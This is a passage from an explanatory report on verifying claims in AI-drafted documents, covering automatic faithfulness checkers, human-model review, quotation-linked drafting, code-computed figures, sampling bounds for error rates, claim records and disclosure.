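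### Inferences that people dispute

Some disagreements about whether a summary is accurate have no clear right answer. Suppose a company announces that its chief executive "will step down in March", and a summary says the executive is leaving the company. Many readers would accept this, but the executive might stay on the board. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), a study of errors in medical text, separates three reasons why annotators disagree: someone missed the relevant information, someone chose the wrong label, or they hold different views. More careful work can fix the first two, but the third needs a rule about which inferences a summary may make.

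Strict rules can make a checker reject acceptable claims. Hobbs and Hinson examined a sample of GauntletScore's mistakes on claims from Wikipedia and found that it often rejected claims over fair paraphrases or trivial missing details. AI agents did this analysis and no person checked it, so it's only a rough guide.

### Sources that are false

Because checkers test only faithfulness, they would pass an accurate summary of the fake ranking of hot-dog-eating journalists.

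Some evidence suggests that false sources also affect judges' scores. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) had models write text from true facts and from versions altered to be false. On a five-point scale for faithfulness, the judge model Kimi scored the texts based on false facts 0.05 points lower on average, and DeepSeek scored them 0.18 points lower. The study also found that the gap between human and model scores depended on whether the input was true. The effect is small, but it suggests that a judge's general knowledge can influence scores that should depend only on whether the text matches its source.

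### What a modest checker is good for

Software can check every claim in a report, including those in the last twenty pages, which a tired reviewer might skip. Human reviewers often miss more than these checkers do. In the experiment with AI-drafted patient messages, physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the planted errors, whereas Readers A and B caught about two thirds of the unsupported claims in LLM-AggreFact. The tasks are too different for a fair comparison, but a less than excellent checker can still improve on an unaided read-through.

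The best evidence for combining the two comes from Google DeepMind. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, built a model that splits a sentence into claims, searches the web for evidence and gives a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each of 1,918 sentences written by Gemini and took the most common verdict. The share of usable runs that agreed with that verdict served as a measure of confidence. They then sent the 280 least certain sentences to people recruited online:

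| Who judged the sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One person | 75.1% |
| Several people, by majority vote | 80.6% |
| The model | 87.7% |
| The model, with people judging the 280 uncertain sentences | 89.3% |
| The same, with people also seeing the model's search results and quotations | 91.3% |

On the 280 sentences the model was least sure about, it was right 60.5% of the time, while people working without help were right 71.3% of the time. Human review added the most on these sentences, and people had to judge only about 15% of the total. The best combination of human and model judgments cut the error rate from 12.3% to 8.7%.

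Search results and quotations improved the reviewers' judgement, but seeing the model's verdict, explanation and confidence score made them rely on the model too much. This is another reason to be cautious about the adjudication study, where people saw the models' verdicts and explanations. As the reviewers got better at the task, even the quotations stopped helping.

The DeepMind study checked claims against the web rather than against a source document, and its reviewers weren't experts. The team also chose the confidence threshold using the same sentences it used to measure the result, which probably makes the combination look slightly better than it is. Still, the GauntletScore results support the same conclusion. When Readers A and B both confidently rated a claim as supported, they were right on 5,837 of 5,911 claims, or 98.7%. Those claims made up only a fifth of the test, but a reviewer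 could reasonably leave them until last.

Letting software rewrite a text based on an automatic checker's feedback is riskier than sending that feedback to a person. Kumar and colleagues had a model revise its answers using feedback from a judge that wasn't given the instructions the answers had to follow. The share of requirements the answers met fell from 84% to 70%. Telling the model to revise without any feedback raised it to 87%.

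## How can an organisation produce reports whose claims are checked?

Checkers catch some errors in a finished report, but an organisation can prevent others by controlling what the model receives and how it writes. It can also make the remaining errors easier to find. Researchers have mostly tested these measures one at a time, often on news articles or with small models, so it's unclear how well they would work in combination.

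### Before the model writes

Someone should first confirm that the software read every file. *FinVeriQA* (Rajpurohit, Phan and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that answers questions about company filings. It extracted only 40 characters when searching for the risk factors in an NVIDIA annual report, because the heading also appears in the table of contents. The corrected version extracted 114,916 characters. Counting the characters extracted from each file takes little effort and would expose this kind of failure. The total should also fit within the model's input limit. Four sections of an AMD filing came to about 58,000 tokens, which exceeded the limit of the prototype's writing model.

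The next step is to restrict the sources to what the report needs. The prototype was given four sections of Meta's filing when it was asked to summarise management's discussion of results, and three of the four paragraphs it wrote summarised the wrong sections.

Adding background material to the prompt may help very little. For *Faithful by Design*, three models wrote 1,800 summaries from clinical-trial records, then another 1,800 with ten related research abstracts added to each prompt. The paper reports that with the abstracts, the average probability of entailment rose by 0.0125 and the share of sentences scoring above 0.5 rose by 0.0130, or about one sentence in 77. With 1,800 pairs of summaries, even a gain too small for readers to notice can be statistically significant (p < 0.0001).

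The gain may not have reduced the main problem, unsupported claims, either. An annotator rated 51 of the original summaries from 1 (a clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful). Unsupported claims scored worst, averaging 1.55, although every prompt had told the model to use only the trial record. The entailment scores had almost no correlation with those ratings (−0.06). One annotator and 51 summaries are limited evidence. The extra retrieval also required a collection of 13,746 abstracts and a search system, which is a lot of work for a gain of one sentence in 77.

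The instructions should also let the tool reply that the source doesn't answer a question. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested 27 models, some both with and without extended reasoning, for a total of 40 combinations. The questions were about the video game *Minecraft*, and the answers to 300 of them appeared only in pages newer than the documents the models could search. With one round of search, 38 of the 40 combinations were more likely to reply that they lacked the answer than with no search. With up to two further rounds, 30 were less likely to do so than with a single round, while average accuracy on answerable questions rose only from 68.5% to 69.3%. A research agent that keeps searching may therefore become more likely to give an answer that its sources don't support.

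Some models answered that the thing in the question did not exist. A financial equivalent would be writing "the fund charges no performance fee" when the document never mentions one. A report template can include "the document does not state this" as an acceptable entry, though some answerable questions will then go unanswered. Thakur and colleagues found that strictly instructing models to use only the supplied passages made them decline many questions they could have answered. The study's search also missed the relevant passage for 9% of answerable questions, so a person should look up any important item that the tool reports as missing.

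### Quotations first, sentences second

*Attributable by Construction* (Guan, 2026) describes a method that collects the evidence before the model writes the summary. A model lists the claims in each document and copies a quotation for each. Ordinary software then searches the document for the quotation and drops the claim if it finds no close match. It groups claims from different documents that mean the same thing, picks the most important groups and gives each an identifier. The model writes from this list and must end every sentence with at least one identifier, which the software turns into a link to the exact words.

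The search for the quotation is essential because models often misquote their sources. *EVis+* (2026), which describes a tool for geoscientists, reports an audit of 1,338 quotations that a model had taken from research papers. Of these, 24.1% matched the papers exactly. Another 68.6%, including many paraphrases, were close enough to trace, and the rest had no adequate match.

Guan had three annotators check 255 claims from each of three systems that summarised news stories:

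| How the system cites | Claims with full support | Time to check one claim |
|---|---|---|
| Whole passages | 68% | 31 seconds |
| Short extracts chosen before writing | 82% | 14 seconds |
| Claims tied to quotations before writing | 89% | 9 seconds |

The third method uses about eight times as much computing as a single request and adds 65 seconds per summary. It saves a reviewer 22 seconds per claim compared with the first method, so it saves time overall once the reviewer has checked three claims. For a report of 100 claims, it would save the reviewer about 37 minutes. These times cover comparing a sentence with text the system has already found. Tracing a claim through an unfamiliar filing takes far longer.

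The link guarantees only that there is a passage to read. The model may still have misread it, or added the wrong year when it rewrote a claim to stand alone. Guan also tried adding the citations after the writing, but their precision was 79% instead of 84%, and 11% of sentences had no citation. The original method also presented both sides of 61% of the conflicts between sources in a set of news stories, compared with 18% for a model simply asked to summarise with citations.

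### Figures from code, references from records

A model can choose a calculation and leave the arithmetic to ordinary code. On 100 financial calculations, Rajpurohit and colleagues found that the small model Mistral-7B got 29% right and the newer Ministral 3 8B got 72%. GPT-5 attempted 50 and got 49 right. Python's perfect score was guaranteed because Python had also produced the answer key. Current models may match or beat GPT-5, but code does the sum in under a thousandth of a millisecond and gives the same answer every time. A fixed template can also print both margins instead of an ambiguous "2% rise".

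A report can calculate a figure correctly but use the wrong company's data. When asked how NVIDIA's revenue had changed, the prototype took figures from a sample file about AMD, calculated the change correctly and presented the result as NVIDIA's. Its built-in check passed the answer because every number matched the prototype's own notes. *VeriFin* (2026) describes a stricter approach, in which software specifies the measure, period, unit, inputs and calculation that a numerical claim requires before testing the claim. The software should also specify the company.

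Rajpurohit and colleagues then measured how much a check's results depend on where its evidence comes from. They changed one figure in each of 60 passages from company filings and had a model answer questions from the altered text. Comparing the answers with the same altered text caught 35% of the errors, while comparing them with the original caught 77%. The 77% is an upper limit because the researchers gave the check the correct passage. Even so, a reviewer should open the filing itself rather than the tool's notes on it.

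References are also more accurate when software copies them from a database. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, asked three models with web search for references to 931 real papers. Only 50.9% of the references were correct in every field. The models then revised their references against records that a free tool had fetched from publishers' data, and the share rose to 78.3%. The revision made only 0.8% of the references worse. When the models searched and consulted the records in a single step, the rate of new errors was 4.8%, so it's better to separate the steps. The improvement may be smaller in practice, because the same tool helped build the answer key.

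An agent can test its links as it writes. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) gave three models a link checker that also searches an archive of old web pages. The share of links that failed fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, and to below 1% for the other two models. The checker couldn't classify another 10% to 20% of links, mostly because websites block automated visits or charge for access. A weaker model used the checker but kept proposing links that the checker had flagged.

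### Favouring the source's words

Software can also push a model towards the source while it chooses each word. Zhang and colleagues do this by adding a bonus to the score of every word that occurs in the source:

$$\tilde{l}(w) = l(w) + \Delta(w)$$

Here $l(w)$ is the model's original score for word $w$, and $\Delta(w)$ is zero for words that aren't in the source. A bonus of 1 multiplies a source word's odds against a word that isn't in the source by about 2.7. If the model gives "Tokyo" twice the probability of "Paris" and only "Paris" is in the source, the bonus makes "Paris" about 1.4 times as likely as "Tokyo". In the simplest version, every source word gets the same bonus. Other versions vary it according to how much the source changes the model's predictions, or how relevant each word seems at that point.

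Three experts compared the most elaborate version with two rival methods on 200 examples, half of them news summaries. They rated it 4.31 out of 5 for faithfulness, and the rivals 4.03 and 3.82. On an automatic measure of factual consistency, the best version for Llama3-8B scored 97.2 on one set of news summaries, where the best rival scored 94.6, and 66.9 on a harder set, where the best rival scored 51.9. The team estimates the extra computing at less than 0.01%.

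These comparisons are with other methods of steering the model, so they don't show how much better the summaries are than ordinary ones. The technique needs access to the model's internal scores, which rules it out for many commercial models. It also works on words rather than claims, so in the false phrase "beating its benchmark", "its" and "benchmark" would both earn a bonus because they appear in the fund text.

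A word limit is much easier to apply, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. In *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models*, Alotaibi, Mughus and Ahmed (2026) had older models summarise 100 Arabic news articles with and without a 50-word limit. With the limit, the share of "inaccurate" verdicts from five judge models fell from 7.20% to 5.04%. However, the whole reduction came from one judge, Llama-70B. For the five models that wrote under both conditions, Llama-70B's rate of "inaccurate" verdicts fell from 13.4% to 2.2%, while the other four judges averaged 5.75% both times. A shorter summary also leaves more out, but a limit can still save the reviewer's time.

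### Checking the draft

Automatic checks of references, quotations, calculations and claims should come first because they take little effort and cover the whole report. A person then has to confirm the problems they flag, since the flags are often wrong. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) corrects an earlier audit that had labelled 17% of references in surveys of AI research as fabricated. Errors in how the audit extracted and classified references caused nearly all of that figure, and the new estimate is about 0.14%.

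Human reviewers should spend most of their time on claims that would change the recommendation if they were false. A loan memo of 100 claims might contain about 15 of these, such as the borrower's debt, its cash flow and the conditions on a refinancing. Checking them at four minutes each takes an hour. The reviewer should read the source passage before seeing the checker's verdict, because the verdict can sway them.

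*Where did you get that?* (2025), a study of summaries for analysts, gives annotators four verdicts to choose from: full support, partial support, no support and unclear. "Partial support" is particularly useful because a reviewer who can only answer "yes" or "no" may pass a sentence that leaves out a condition stated in the source. To catch omissions, the reviewer also has to read the parts of the source that the decision depends on.

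### How many of the other claims to sample

A random sample can show how bad the unreviewed claims might be. If a share $p$ of them is wrong, the chance that $n$ randomly chosen claims are all correct is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

So 100 claims without an error still allow an error rate of about 3%.

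| Claims checked, no errors found | Upper bound on the error rate | Time at four minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 2 hours |
| 100 | 3% | 6 hours 40 minutes |
| 300 | 1% | 20 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 200 hours |

If the reviewer finds one error in 100, the bound rises to about 4.7%. Errors tend to cluster, so the reviewer should also check the claims near any error and other claims from the same source.

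Checking a random sample of 300 claims is impractical for a single report, but an organisation can pool smaller samples, such as five claims from each of 60 reports. The pooled sample measures how well the whole process works, but it doesn't show that any particular report is accurate. Software should pick the claims, since people tend to pick ones that are easy to check.

The formula also assumes that the reviewer notices every error in the sample. If reviewers notice only half, the bound for 100 claims with no errors found is about 6%. An organisation can estimate the share that reviewers notice by planting a few known errors in the samples and counting how many the reviewers find, provided it removes the planted errors before publication.

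### A record for every claim

Many tools keep a log of their searches and the pages they opened. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, argue that such logs are inadequate because they don't link each claim to the evidence for it. They propose judging a system by how many of its claims have such links, whether the linked evidence supports them, whether it discloses conflicting evidence, and how much effort an audit takes.

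A usable record can be a spreadsheet with one row per claim. For the fund text, an entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The fund lagged its benchmark by 0.9 percentage points in 2025, before fees |
| Source | Annual report 2025, page 4, saved copy |
| Passage | "returned 4.2% before fees, against 5.1% for its benchmark" |
| Calculation | 5.1 − 4.2 = 0.9, in code |
| Automatic check | Supported; name and version of the checker |
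| Human verdict | Full support; reviewer's name and date |
| Carries the decision? | Yes |

The saved copy preserves the source text if the web page changes. If the checker later proves faulty, the organisation can use the version number to find every claim that version passed.

*ProvenanceTrace* (Saxena, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) describes a prototype that creates such links automatically. It gives each claim a status, its evidence and an owner, and checks numbers more strictly for value, unit and scale. In a test on investment questions, an average run took 85 seconds, mostly to run the agents that wrote the answer. The prototype marked 87.4% of 23,093 claims as supported, but a language model made those judgements and people didn't check them.

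There is no evidence that records reduce errors. *ResearchLoop* (2026), which describes a similar ledger for research papers, explicitly does not claim that the ledger improves quality. The reason to keep a record is that a later reader can see what somebody checked. *ScientistOne* (2026) applies its standard of evidence whether a person or a machine wrote the paper, and an organisation would do well to copy that. Otherwise staff could avoid recording checks on a sentence by saying that they wrote it themselves.

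### Disclosure and signatures

*The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity* (George, 2026) argues that readers need to know enough about how AI was used to judge how far to trust a report, though they don't need to see every prompt. "We used AI in preparing this report" is too vague. A more useful note would be: "A language model drafted sections 2 to 4 from the 12 documents listed. Two analysts checked all 15 claims behind the recommendation and a random 30 of the rest, and corrected two." Such a note takes a minute to write from a record of the checks, and is hard to write honestly without having done them.

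George also wants governments to audit references before publication, as they audit budgets, and to pay for trained reviewers. These measures would cost more than a disclosure note but would prevent more errors.

A person has to sign the report, because a tool can't be held responsible for it. A single signature at the end gives little assurance if the signatory only read the prose. It works better for each reviewer to sign for the claims they compared with a source, such as an accountant for the figures and a lawyer for the cases. A senior person then signs to confirm that the record is complete and the remaining risk is acceptable. The publishing system should block any report without those signatures, since the two American judges' review procedures failed when drafts bypassed them.

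### Should some uses wait?

Some people would keep language models out of certain work until error rates fall. Their strongest evidence comes from medicine. *Faithful by Design* calls even a low hallucination rate unacceptable in summaries of clinical trials, where an invented benefit or missing side effect can change a treatment. It cites a study by Asgari and colleagues, in which clinicians labelled 12,999 sentences from generated medical summaries. They found hallucinations in 1.47% of the sentences, and 44% of those could have affected diagnosis or care. If these serious errors occurred independently, a 20-sentence summary would have about a 12% chance of containing at least one. The entailment scores described above don't reliably find them.

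George also points out that some decisions can't be reversed. An appeals court can undo a bad ruling, but a threat assessment may lead to action within hours. George knows of no public case in which AI-generated citations undermined a nuclear assessment, and opposes any general slowdown in government use of AI.

The opposing view is that a checked AI draft is better than what a person can write alone in the time available. George points to overstretched aid agencies and foreign ministries, which can use AI to read reports in languages their staff don't know. Guan's experiment shows that a well-designed draft can be quick to check. People working alone also make mistakes. In the hospital audit, physicians' own notes left out many of the same items as the AI drafts. In Google DeepMind's fact-checking experiment, people and a model together were right more often than either alone.

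None of these studies compared a group given a checked AI draft with a group starting from a blank page under the same deadline. Until someone does, neither side can show that its policy produces fewer errors. The condition "until error rates fall" also needs a specific threshold. To show that the rate is below one error in 1,000 claims, for example, an organisation would have to check about 3,000 claims without finding an error, which takes around 200 hours.

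For now, a workable rule is to use a full AI draft only if someone can check the claims the decision depends on before anyone acts on them. Checking 20 such claims at four minutes each takes 80 minutes, which is too long if the decision is due in an hour. In that case, the tool could still find and quote the relevant passages, and a person could write the report from those. If the decision is due tomorrow, the organisation can use a full draft, as long as it reserves the 80 minutes for checking before it sets the deadline for the writing.
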